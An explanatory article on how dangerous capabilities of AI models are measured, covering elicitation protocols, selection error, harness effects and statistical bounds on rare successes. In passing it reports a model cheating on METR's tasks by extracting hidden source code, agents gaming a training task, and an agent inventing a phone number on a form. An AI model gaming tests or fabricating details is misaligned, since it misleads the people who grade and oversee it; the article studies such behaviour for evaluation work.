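METR described an early version of the procedure in its March 2024 guidelines, and government bodies have since produced their own. In July 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) summarised the checklist it uses in its own tests in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*. In January 2026, the US standards agency, NIST, announced a draft guide, NIST AI 800-2, in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The draft covers tests of language models that a computer runs and grades. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, published by the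 International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in July 2026, builds on that draft and adds detail on elicitation. The network's members are the European Union and nine countries, including the UK and the US.

These documents have a common outline. Suppose a team has 200 hacking exercises and wants to know how many a new model can solve.

The team first decides whose misuse the test represents, since that determines the elicitation budget. According to UK AISI, threat actors differ in their prompting skill, their knowledge of the subject and how much computing power they can afford. The team then runs the model with a plain prompt and default settings to get a baseline for measuring how much elicitation improves performance. UK AISI cites research in which elicitation improved performance about as much as training a model with 5 to 20 times the computing power.

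Early runs also show whether the model is working properly. Companies that host models sometimes compress or misconfigure them, so the International Network advises evaluators to compare their first results with the developer's published scores.

Next, the team divides its exercises into three non-overlapping sets. The network suggests 2 to 5 exercises for exploring by hand, 70–80% of the total for tuning, and 20–30% for the final evaluation. With 200 exercises, the split could be 5, 145 and 50. The team must not look at the evaluation set during tuning. The network calls tuning on the data used for the final result "one of the most common and consequential mistakes" in elicitation.

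Much of the work is finding out why the model failed. The team reads transcripts, which record everything the model wrote and did in each run. UK AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes an analysis of 6,390 transcripts that found refusals and faults in tool use as well as the models' own mistakes. METR's guidelines help teams identify spurious failures, many of which are mistakes that an attentive person without expertise in the subject could spot and correct. These failures tend to recur in the same direction, as when a model always assumes a task is easier than it is. METR has a separate category for tradeoffs, where a fix helps on one task and hurts on another. For example, a model that checks every step may run out of budget on a long task, but telling it to check less would cause errors elsewhere.

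The team then changes something, such as the prompt or the tools, and reruns the tuning tasks. METR suggests stopping once the team has dealt with every spurious failure and has either addressed all the other major types of failure or addressed the five biggest causes and found that new ones keep appearing. The International Network asks evaluators to record each setting they tried, including the ones they discarded, and to justify the final choice. Readers need that record because a low score after three prompts is much weaker evidence than the same score after three hundred.

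Finally, the team freezes its configuration (the prompt, tools and settings) and runs it on the 50 evaluation tasks. If the score is far below the tuning score, the team has probably fitted its method to quirks of the tuning tasks. METR also asks researchers to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the result dramatically, and suggests later having another team try to improve it to check the declaration.

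### Selection error and held-out tasks

The final measurement is necessary because the best score in a search is usually too high. Suppose the team tries 20 configurations on 50 independent tasks each, and every configuration has a true success rate of 30%. Chance spreads the scores around 30% with a standard deviation of √(0.3 × 0.7 / 50), or about 6.5 percentage points. The largest of 20 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the best observed score averages about

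30% + 1.87 × 6.5% ≈ 42%

even though no configuration is better than any other. The error grows with the number of configurations and shrinks with the number of tasks.

| Configurations tried | Tasks for each | True success rate | Average of the best observed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 30% | 30% |
| 5 | 50 | 30% | 38% |
| 20 | 50 | 30% | 42% |
| 100 | 50 | 30% | 47% |
| 20 | 500 | 30% | 34% |

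These figures apply when the scores vary independently, but evaluators usually test all the configurations on the same tasks. If some tasks are easy for every configuration and others are hard for all of them, the scores move together and the error is smaller.

Testing the top-scoring configuration on held-out tasks removes the error. Its luck on the tuning tasks does not carry over to 50 fresh ones, so its score there averages 30%, whichever configuration came top. That score is imprecise, because 50 tasks give a 95% margin of about 13 points either way. The correction also works only once. If the team runs all 20 configurations on the held-out tasks and reports the best score, or goes back to tuning after a disappointing result, the error returns. One safeguard is to have someone else keep the tasks. NIST (2026) has launched a programme that tests models on data it keeps sealed.

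METR's procedure can reintroduce some of the error, because it allows testers to fix spurious failures on the test tasks and rerun those tasks. Suppose the model solves 15 of 50 tasks, and the team reruns 10 of the failures after a fix that does nothing. If the true success rate is 30%, about three of the reruns will succeed anyway, which raises the score from 30% to 36%. A team could avoid this by rerunning every task that the bug might have affected, including the ones the model solved.

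A score can be too high because of selection and too low because of under-elicitation at the same time. Suppose a twenty-first configuration, which nobody tried, would solve 60% of the tasks. The 42% is then 12 points too high as an estimate of the chosen configuration's performance and 18 points too low as an estimate of the attainable capability. The held-out measurement of 30% is right for the chosen configuration but even further below what the model can do. Although 42% is closer to 60%, the team should report 30%, because the size of the selection error depends on the number of tasks and configurations, not on how much better the untried method is. The team should also keep searching if it has the resources.

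Noise can also lead the team to choose the wrong configuration. Suppose one of the 20 configurations has a true success rate of 40% and the other 19 have 30%. With 50 tuning tasks, the team will pick the better one only about 38% of the time. Otherwise it will pick a worse one that scored well by luck, and the held-out score will be an accurate estimate of that configuration's 30% success rate, even though the model can reach 40%. Testers with few tasks can therefore get an inflated tuning score and under-elicit the model in the same experiment.

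### How much configuration and budget matter

An untried configuration could plausibly double a model's score. In September 2026, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's newest flagship model, on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results under two harnesses (the software that connects a model to a test). In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for the model, which preserve its hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations.

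| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Rounded cost, Standard harness | Rounded cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

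A tester who had only the Standard harness could have tried all six levels of reasoning effort and concluded that Astra's limit was about 63%. More runs would have narrowed the confidence interval but left the estimate about 37 points too low. With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even with reasoning effort set to none. Selection error does not plausibly explain the adapter's top score of 99.9%, since its six scores differed by only about 3 points.

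The costs also show that spending more does not always make elicitation more effective. In the Standard harness, the run with maximum reasoning effort cost the least of the six and performed best. The attainable capability, C(B), never falls as the budget grows, but it assumes the money is spent in the best way, and a team can easily spend more on a worse method.

ARC Prize keeps the Standard harness because it gives every company's model the same minimal interface, which makes the scores comparable. The International Network says evaluators should always grade outputs in the same way, but how far they standardise prompts should depend on whether they want to compare models or find out what one model can do. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes a widely repeated comparison, which also appeared in TNW's own coverage, between Astra's 99.9% and the 7.8% scored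 by GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. The two scores came from different harnesses. On the Standard harness, which produced Sol's score, Astra scored 62.7%.

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced 68 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved in August 2026. A model must prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check the proof. Each model had one attempt per problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. Astra solved two of the 68 problems, and four other models solved none.

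Epoch AI also made less systematic attempts with larger budgets and varied set-ups. Across all attempts, including the benchmark run, Astra solved five problems. The three additional ones cost between $363 and $1,384 per solution, so the $300 limit would have cut off every attempt that solved them. Chance also mattered, since Astra solved one of the three in two of four attempts and each of the other two in one of three attempts. It solved the two problems from the benchmark run in every attempt, six at one and four at the other. The whole effort cost over $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the benchmark run, and 172 attempts at the remaining problems produced no solutions.

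Epoch AI rightly keeps 3% as Astra's benchmark score, because the other models did not get the extra attempts. Five is the better estimate of what Astra can do with a few hundred thousand dollars, though it is only a lower limit. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October 2026, but that total includes solutions from any source, so it does not measure Astra's ability.

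The rules for scoring can matter as much as the harness. METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. The time horizon is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon under three rules:

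| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given |

The estimate is 11.3 hours if we assume Sol would have failed every task on which it cheated, and 270 hours if we assume it would have solved them all honestly. Analysts of drug trials sometimes count patients who drop out all as failures and then all as successes, to see how far the result depends on them. Here the result depends almost entirely on how the cheating attempts are counted. Discarding those attempts is no better, because it left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate.

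METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It concluded that Sol was not far beyond other leading models, based on the general trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. The right rule also depends on the danger in question. Extracting hidden source code is cheating in a programming test, but it is fairly good evidence of an ability to hack.

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) argues that external testers often have much less time and access than the people they are meant to represent, and that this makes them miss capabilities. Two outside groups, one of them UK AISI, had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. With more time, testers can adapt and debug their tests, and with a version of the model that does not refuse, they can measure capabilities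 that its safeguards would hide. Someone who wants to misuse a released model can spend months on it, so a five-day external test estimates C(B) at a smaller budget B than most serious threat actors would have.

### OpenAI's worst-case fine-tuning study

The budget is hardest to limit when a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Anyone can then train the model further, and the developer can't stop them or withdraw the model. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI approached this problem before it released its gpt-oss models in 2025.

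To simulate an attacker, the researchers trained versions of gpt-oss to be as capable as they could make them in biology and hacking, then compared them with other models on tests of dangerous capabilities. The trained versions did worse than OpenAI's o3, a closed model that the company had judged to be below its "High" risk threshold in both fields. Compared with other open-weight models, gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological capabilities available, but it did not substantially advance the frontier. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the models.

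This is a much better test than running the released version and counting refusals. OpenAI's staff probably had more skill and computing power than most people who would try the same thing, so their result is a reasonable estimate of the capability those people could have reached in 2025. It is less reliable for later years, because the weights remain public while training methods improve. Any error in OpenAI's assessment of o3 also affects the comparison with that model. If the company under-elicited o3, a score below o3's would be less reassuring than it seems.

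### Why one success can be enough

Most of the results so far are rates, but a safety decision may depend on whether a model can do something at all. The UK AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, on a cyber range, a simulated network for practising attacks. The model completed all 32 steps of the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. An exact 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from about 7% to 65% (the next section explains the method).

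That interval would be close to useless in a drug trial, but here the wide range matters less. If attempts are independent, an attacker who wants a 95% chance of at least one success needs 3 attempts at a rate of 65% and 42 at a rate of 7%. The difference affects the attacker's costs and the risk of detection, but at either rate the model can carry out the attack. (A real company's staff might notice the first few failures and respond, in which case the attempts would not be independent.)

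When a model completes an attack on a cyber range, evaluators don't need a control group to attribute the success to the model, because the network would not have been breached without an attacker. In a drug trial, by contrast, one recovery proves little without a control group, because the patient might have recovered anyway.

Testers also have to rule out other explanations for a success. A human may have supplied the difficult step, the solution may have been in the training data, or the model may have exploited a bug in the scoring. A lucky guess could explain a correct answer to a multiple-choice question, but it is very unlikely to explain a chain of 32 steps that has worked three times. Selection error does not threaten the conclusion, because trying many configurations and reporting the best inflates a success rate but can't turn an invalid proof into one that Lean accepts. Epoch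 AI's *About FrontierMath* accordingly describes AI's contributions to research mathematics as "an existence proof", while leaving other questions open.

In other respects, a success establishes less than a rate does. It does not show how much the model adds to what a person could do alone, which an uplift trial measures. It also does not show that the model could defeat a different network with alert defenders.

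### Open-world evaluations

In *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues base a method on the value of single successes. An open-world evaluation gives a model one or a handful of long, messy tasks, preferably in the real world. People may step in when the model gets stuck, and the evaluators study the records of the model's actions rather than compute an average. The team is now running a series of these evaluations under the name CRUX.

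Kapoor and colleagues begin their argument for small samples with cost. One Anthropic researcher spent about $20,000 to have Claude write a compiler, a program that translates code into a form that computers can run. An experiment like that is too expensive to repeat hundreds of times, so a benchmark with hundreds of tasks has to use smaller ones. Kapoor and colleagues argue that large numbers of tasks are needed only to measure average performance. To find the best a model can do, they think it makes more sense to spend the money on a few serious attempts and to help the model past obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested, such as a website's CAPTCHA.

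In their first experiment, the researchers asked an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 to write a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. They chose the task more for its paperwork than its programming. The agent had to write a privacy policy, fill in Apple's forms and pass a review by Apple's staff. After two dry runs to find faults in the set-up, the agent built and submitted a breathing-exercise app in 45 minutes, and Apple approved it 10 days later. The experiment cost about $1,000. Only about $25 of that was spent on building and submitting the app, and most of the rest was spent on having the agent repeatedly check whether Apple had replied.

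The agent needed one avoidable intervention, when it could not find login details the team had already given it. It also invented a phone number for Apple's form. The team had to intervene four other times because of Apple's requirements or flaws in the set-up. Kapoor and colleagues told Apple about the result four weeks before publishing it, because spammers might soon be able to submit thousands of apps this way.

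One success was enough to justify that warning. If each attempt costs $25 and a spammer can make thousands of attempts, it matters little to Apple whether the agent succeeds 30% or 90% of the time. The researchers also told the agent that it was in a test. That would be a problem in a study of how a model normally behaves, but they reasoned that an agent that completes the task has shown the ability whether or not it knew about the test.

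Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge several limits of the method. With one or a few runs, the variation between runs may be larger than the difference between two models, so the results can't be used to rank models. Other researchers can't repeat the experiment exactly, because websites and reviewers change. An agent with internet access may have found a solution online instead of working one out, in which case it could fail on a task that nobody has solved before. The records may be hundreds of millions of tokens long, too many for anyone to read in full, and judging the result may require an expert.

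The hardest problem is deciding how much of a success to credit to the model. In one experiment that Kapoor and colleagues survey, researchers asked Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex to train a small AI model to work as a general-purpose computer. Working alone, both agents failed and gamed the task. With human guidance, Claude Code succeeded. Its success shows what the agent could do with those particular researchers, which is the right measure for a threat actor with similar expertise, but the unaided failures may be more relevant for a threat actor without it. Kapoor and colleagues ask evaluators to document when, why and how people intervened, so that readers can judge which case applies.

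## Bounds on rare events from repeated test runs

One genuine success can show that a model is able to do something. If every run fails, testers can't prove that the model is unable to do it, but they can calculate how high its success rate could be before that many failures in a row would be surprising. This rare-event bound is an upper confidence limit on the rate of an event seen rarely or never in testing.

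### The rule of three

If each run succeeds with probability p and the runs are independent, the probability that all n of them fail is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the value of p that brings this probability down to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Loke, Price and Herxheimer (2007), in *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, recommend it for samples of more than 30. With 10 clean runs, the rule gives a limit of 30%, while the exact limit is 26%.

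The 3 comes from the choice of 95% confidence. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) gives the exact limit for any confidence level as 1 − α^(1/n), where α is the accepted chance of error. Its example is cisplatin, a cancer drug that permanently damages the hearing of up to 31% of patients at a common starting dose. If 7 patients take cisplatin with a protective treatment and none loses hearing, researchers can conclude with 90% confidence that the rate under the treatment is below 31%. They would need 9 patients for 95% confidence.

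The rule applies to drug safety studies, such as one of methoxyflurane, an inhaled painkiller for emergencies. In the 1960s, doctors used the drug as an anaesthetic at high doses that damaged kidneys and livers. The UK regulator therefore asked for a safety study of the low-dose version after its approval. Qizilbash, Kataria and colleagues (2023), in *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting*, planned to follow 1,250 patients. If none had a liver problem, the upper limit would be 3/1,250, or 2.4 per 1,000.

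Some emergency patients develop liver problems whatever painkiller they receive, so the researchers planned for about 16 cases. Liver problems occurred in 23 of 1,236 patients (1.9%), compared with 33 of 1,101 who received other painkillers (3.0%).

With events in the data, the rule of three no longer applies, but the same reasoning does. For k events in n runs, the exact 95% upper limit is the value of p at which k or fewer events would occur only 5% of the time:

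Σ (from i = 0 to k) C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the n runs succeed. For 23 events among 1,236 patients, solving numerically gives an upper limit of about 2.6%. A two-sided interval puts 2.5% in each tail instead of 5% in one. For example, 3 successes in 10 attempts at UK AISI's cyber range give an interval of 7% to 65%. Three or more successes would occur about 2.5% of the time at a true rate of 7%, as would three or fewer at a true rate of 65%.

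| Successes in 300 runs | Observed rate | Exact 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.99% |
| 1 | 0.33% | 1.57% |
| 2 | 0.67% | 2.08% |
| 3 | 1.00% | 2.56% |
| 5 | 1.67% | 3.47% |

Loke and colleagues add that when a test finds no successes, we should ask how thoroughly anyone looked for them. If an automatic grader misses half of a model's successes, 300 runs without a detected success give an upper limit on the model's success rate of about 2%, not 1%.

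### From one run to a thousand attempts

A threat actor may make many attempts, so a limit of 1% per run does not rule out a high overall chance of success. At a success rate of 1%, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 independent attempts is 1 − 0.99^1,000, or more than 99.99%. The 300 clean runs are therefore compatible with near-certain success for anyone who can make 1,000 attempts and recognise one that worked.

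For the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts to be no more than 5%, the success rate per attempt must be no higher than about 0.005%. Showing this takes 60,000 attempts without a success by the rule of three (3/0.00005), or 58,400 by the exact formula. At Epoch AI's limit of $300 per attempt on its Erdős problems, 60,000 attempts could cost up to $18 million.

The number of clean test runs needed is proportional to the number of later misuse attempts they must cover. For n clean runs to cover N attempts, (1 − p)^n = 0.05 and (1 − p)^N = 0.95 must hold at the same p. Dividing the logarithms gives n/N = ln 0.05 / ln 0.95, or about 58. Testers therefore need about 58 clean runs for each attempt they expect a threat actor to make, or about 300 per attempt to hold the risk to 1% instead of 5%.

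| Later attempts | Clean runs to hold the risk to 50% | To 5% | To 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 43 | 580 | 3,000 |
| 100 | 430 | 5,800 | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 4,300 | 58,000 | 300,000 |

These are requirements for ruling a risk out, not predictions. After 300 clean runs, the true rate may well be zero. A Bayesian who starts by treating every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely would put the chance of at least one success in the next 1,000 attempts at 1,000/1,301, or about 77%. That figure depends heavily on the starting assumption, and someone with good reason to think the model incapable would get a much lower one.

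### Testing whether a rate is below a threshold

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, turn this kind of bound into a formal test. They observe that evaluators readily produce evidence that a model can do something but rarely produce rigorous evidence that it can't. Their test starts from a safety threshold p₀ and presumes the model dangerous. The hypothesis to reject is

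p ≥ p₀

and the tester rejects it if so few successes would be improbable at a rate of p₀. With a threshold of 1% and a 5% chance of error, 299 clean runs are enough, because 0.99^299 is just under 5%.

A test that allows no successes requires the fewest runs, but it fails many models whose true success rate is below the threshold. A model with a true rate of 0.1% has a 26% chance of succeeding at least once in 299 runs. Allowing one or two successes means fewer such models fail, but the test then requires more runs.

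| Successes allowed | Runs needed for p₀ = 1% | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.1% | Chance of passing if it is 0.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 74% | 41% |
| 1 | 473 | 92% | 59% |
| 2 | 628 | 97% | 71% |

A test's power is the chance that a model passes when its true success rate is below the threshold. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi derive exact power curves and apply their methods to published evaluations. They find that several widely cited negative results were underpowered at the thresholds their policy claims implied. Even if a model never succeeds in 50 runs, the upper limit on its success rate is 5.8%, so the evaluator cannot establish a rate below 1%.

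Because the thresholds were inferred from policy claims, a developer could object that it never meant to promise a rate as low as 1%. The developer could avoid this dispute by publishing its intended rate before testing begins.

### Stopping a test early

Testers can't recalculate the ordinary limit as they go and stop when it looks good. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) explains that each additional look is another chance for the result to pass by luck. For example, a tester might plan 299 runs, extend to 473 if any succeed, and extend again to 628 if more than one has succeeded by then. Each stage has an error rate of 5% by itself, but together they would clear a model with a true success rate of exactly 1% about 9% of the time.

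Bukkapatnam and Karuturi use the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald devised in the 1940s for this situation. With a threshold of 1%, it could work as follows:

1. The tester chooses a second rate, p₁, that would be low enough to clear the model, say 0.1%.
2. The tester keeps a running ratio that starts at 1. After each run, they multiply it by the probability of that result at p₁ divided by its probability at p₀. A failure multiplies the ratio by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009. A success multiplies it by 0.001/0.01, or 0.1.
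3. If the ratio reaches 20, the tester stops and concludes that the rate is below 1%.
4. If the ratio falls to 1/20, the tester stops and does not clear the model.
5. If the ratio is anywhere in between, the tester does another run.

The threshold of 20 is 1 divided by the accepted error of 5%. If a model's true rate is 1%, the ratio has at most a 5% chance of reaching 20, however long the test continues, so the tester can check the ratio after every run.

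The ratio reaches 20 after 332 consecutive failures. One success divides it by ten, and the model needs about 255 more failures to make up for that. A second success within the first 179 runs ends the test, so a model that succeeds 10% of the time will usually be ruled out after a few dozen runs.

If the true rate is 0.1%, this test takes about 420 runs on average, a third fewer than the 628-run test with similar error rates. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report savings of up to 40% when the capability is truly absent. These savings are relative to fixed tests that allow for a chance success. No test can clear a model at the 1% threshold in fewer than 299 runs, because a model with a true rate of exactly 1% has more than a 5% chance of failing 298 runs in a row.

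The choice of p₁, the alternative rate, is a weak point of Wald's method. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), which examines the method for automated driving, finds that the usual choice is arbitrary and greatly affects the amount of testing. Here, raising p₁ from 0.1% to 0.5% would increase the minimum number of clean runs from 332 to 595.

Stopping a fixed test early is harmless when the remaining runs can't change the result. *Early Detection of Treatments Side Effect* (2024) proves that a test monitoring a drug or vaccine can stop once side effects exceed a preset number, with no loss of power compared with the full-length test. In the 628-run test above, the third success determines the result, so testing can stop there.

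Stopping rules designed for ordinary benchmarks can end testing too early to detect rare successes. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes a tool from UK AISI that stops testing once an estimate is precise enough. In nine validation settings, it removed between 57% and 97% of the planned runs and reached equivalent overall conclusions. But when a model always fails, the estimate becomes precise after relatively few runs. By the rule of three, about 60 runs without a success give an interval from 0 to 5%. A tester who required only that much precision would stop long before a 1-in-200 success was likely to appear.

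Pilditch's tool therefore treats the interval as five times its actual width whenever the estimated success rate falls below 1%. By the same arithmetic, that would raise the number of clean runs needed from 60 to about 300. None of the nine settings triggered this safeguard, because the lowest success rate among them was about 5%. Pilditch tested it separately.

### Several capabilities at once

A developer may test for 20 dangerous capabilities. If all 20 rates were exactly at the threshold and each test had a 5% error rate, the chance of wrongly clearing at least one capability would be 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%.

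Bukkapatnam and Karuturi offer two corrections. One, the Bonferroni correction, divides the accepted error by the number of tests, so each of 20 tests would use 0.25% instead of 5%. With a threshold of 1%, this raises the requirement from 299 clean runs per capability to 597. Going from one test to 20 only about doubles the runs needed for each, because the requirement grows with the logarithm of the number of tests.

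Simes's correction is less strict. The tester ranks the 20 P values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.25%, the next with 0.5%, and so on up to 5%. If any P value is at or below its limit, the tester rejects the hypothesis that all 20 capabilities are at or above the threshold. Rejection alone shows only that at least one capability is below the threshold, which gives a safety team little reassurance, so the developer would need a follow-up procedure to identify which ones are.

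A developer needs to correct for multiple tests if it wants to announce separately which capabilities are absent, but not if it will release the model only when it passes all 20 tests. In the second case, if any capability is at or above its threshold, the model has at most a 5% chance of passing that capability's test, and therefore at most a 5% chance of passing all 20.

Requiring a model to pass all 20 tests can also reject a safe model. If all 20 true rates were a safe 0.1% and the tests were independent, a model would pass all 20 tests about once in 400 tries with 299 runs per test, and 59% of the time with 628 runs per test.

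### Runs that are not independent

All of these calculations assume that the runs are independent. That is reasonable for 300 runs of one prompt on one copy of a server, and the 1% limit applies to that prompt and server. But testers usually want to know about a type of task, and they get their 300 runs by repeating 30 tasks 10 times each.

Suppose a model can always break into 1 server in 20 and never into the others. A random sample of 30 servers would contain no vulnerable ones with probability 0.95^30, or 21%, and repeating each attempt ten times would not change that. With a random sample of 300 different servers, the probability would be less than one in a million.

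The intraclass correlation measures how far runs on the same task resemble each other. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) defines it as the share of the total variance in results that comes from differences between tasks, the rest coming from inconsistency on the same task. More runs per task average out the inconsistency but leave the differences between tasks as they were. If ρ is the correlation and testers run each task m times, the standard approximation for the effective sample size is

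n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With 30 tasks, 10 runs each and an assumed ρ of 0.5, the 300 runs are equivalent to 300/5.5, or about 55, independent runs. This raises the upper limit from 1% to more than 5%.

| How testers spend 300 runs, with ρ = 0.5 | Effective runs | 95% upper limit if all fail |
|---|---|---|
| 300 tasks, 1 run each | 300 | 1.0% |
| 100 tasks, 3 runs each | 150 | 2.0% |
| 30 tasks, 10 runs each | 55 | 5.3% |
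| 10 tasks, 30 runs each | 19 | 14% |

Testers who want to bound the success rate over a type of task should use new tasks rather than repeat old ones where they can. Repeats are still necessary to find out whether a particular task has a success rate of 1% or 0.1%, since 10 runs without a success leave an upper limit of 26% for that task. Drug researchers have the same problem with subgroups. The methoxyflurane group included 57 people with diabetes, and even if none of them had had a liver problem, the upper limit for diabetics would have been about 5%.

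The value of 0.5 is an assumption that can't be checked when every run fails, because there is no variance to divide between tasks and runs. Testers have to estimate the correlation from similar tasks on which the model sometimes succeeds, or calculate the limit for several values of ρ. The safest choice is ρ = 1, which counts each of the 30 tasks once and gives a limit of 9.5%.

Repeated runs of a test also share a prompt, a set of tools and a scaffold. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) measured how much these affect scores by running many configurations of AI agents several times each. In data pooled over three tasks, differences between configurations accounted for 39% of the variance in scores. The other 61% was variation between runs of the same configuration, and repeating a test can average out only that part.

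### Prompts, tools and tasks that nobody tested

A larger sample of tasks helps only if it is drawn from the same distribution as the tasks that matter. A threat actor picks the prompts, tools and targets that work rather than drawing at random from the evaluator's set. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) lists the inability to establish upper bounds on capabilities as one of the limits of evaluations.

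In *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, another ICML paper, Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026) work out mathematically when tests under some conditions can support a claim about other conditions. They define a capability over a family of tasks, for instance as a model's average error in each of m environments. An environment is a probability distribution over queries, such as the questions a hospital's staff would ask. The tester wants to estimate the average error in every environment to within ε of its true value.

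If the environments have nothing in common, results from one are no evidence about another, so the tester has to sample each separately and the number of queries grows in proportion to m/ε². This holds even if the tester works adaptively, choosing each query based on earlier answers. It also holds if the tester asks only about the worst environment, because the tester doesn't know in advance which one it is.

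That last result matters for attainable capability, which is a maximum over elicitation methods. If each method counts as an environment and performance under one gives no information about performance under another, then finding the maximum is as hard as measuring every method. Real methods have things in common, which makes the problem somewhat easier, but testers rarely know how much the methods share.

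When environments overlap, one set of queries can serve for all of them. Suppose chemistry questions make up 1% of the test queries but 2% of a hospital's. The tester counts each chemistry result twice when estimating the hospital's average, and reweights every other kind of query in the same way. This works as long as no environment depends heavily on queries that are rare in the test. Wu and colleagues measure the mismatch with a quantity V, the χ²-radius, which is the mismatch that remains for the worst-covered environment under the best possible choice of test queries. The number of queries needed is then at most proportional to

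(1 + V) × ln(m/δ) / ε²

where δ is the accepted chance of error. For 1,000 environments that each spread evenly over half of a shared pool of queries, V is at most 1. With δ at 5%, the factor in front of 1/ε² falls from 1,000 to about 20, ignoring constants.

Wu and colleagues also prove that no such shortcut exists in general for claims about every input. The proof compares a program that never fails with one that fails only on a small block of inputs at an unknown position. The two give identical results unless the tester queries an input in that block. There are about 1.1 trillion possible 40-bit inputs, and a billion queries would have less than a 23% chance of hitting a block of 250. The tester could truthfully report a tiny average failure rate, but a person who knew one of the 250 inputs could make the program fail every time.

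The theorem is about small logical circuits. Wu and colleagues expect something similar to hold for neural networks, but do not prove it. The theorem also covers only black-box testing, in which the tester sees a system's outputs but not its internal workings. Some structured programs are exceptions. Any faulty parity function, for example, is wrong on exactly half of all inputs, so a few random queries expose it. Nobody has shown that language models have a structure that would spread their dangerous successes widely enough to be found this way. Wu and colleagues recommend that anyone who certifies a capability should state which family of tasks the claim covers and what they have assumed about that family.

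### When the bound does transfer

The calculation is sound when the system is fixed, its queries come from a defined source and the number of attempts is known. Accidents in ordinary use can come close to meeting these conditions. For example, a company that wants to know how often a coding agent will delete a customer's database without anyone trying to cause it can sample past requests, run the agent on them and treat the results as draws from the distribution the agent will face.

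In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) bound the probability that the next session will bring a new kind of failure, because a developer can fix or plan for the failures it has already seen. The classic Good-Turing estimate of this probability is the share of observations whose kind has appeared exactly once. If 12 kinds of failure have each appeared once in 1,000 sessions, the probability is roughly 1.2%.

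Li and colleagues replace this estimate with an upper limit that stays valid however often the developer checks it, so testing can stop as soon as the limit falls below a chosen threshold. On records of real coding sessions, their limit was tighter than a Good–Turing bound corrected for repeated checking. They also use reweighting to handle test queries drawn from a different distribution than deployment queries, and they extend the method to failures that a cheap, imperfect AI grader labels first.

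Each condition can easily fail after release. If the company changes the model, the prompt or the tools, the earlier runs came from a different system. The tested requests stop being representative if customers begin to use the agent for new work, or if an attacker deliberately sends requests unlike them.

The number of attempts also grows the longer a product is in use. If a company's agent handles 1,000 requests a day, 60,000 clean runs can put an upper bound of 5% on the chance of an accident in one day. The same bound for a year would require about 21 million clean runs. This is why some researchers try to forecast rare failures from the tail of a much smaller sample.

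## Forecasting rare outputs from the tail of test results

When a test produces no harmful answers, a rare-event bound doesn't account for how close the model came to giving one. If 1,000 queries produce no harmful answer, the rule of three puts the average rate below 0.3% per query. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) points out that a sample with no events can't distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰.

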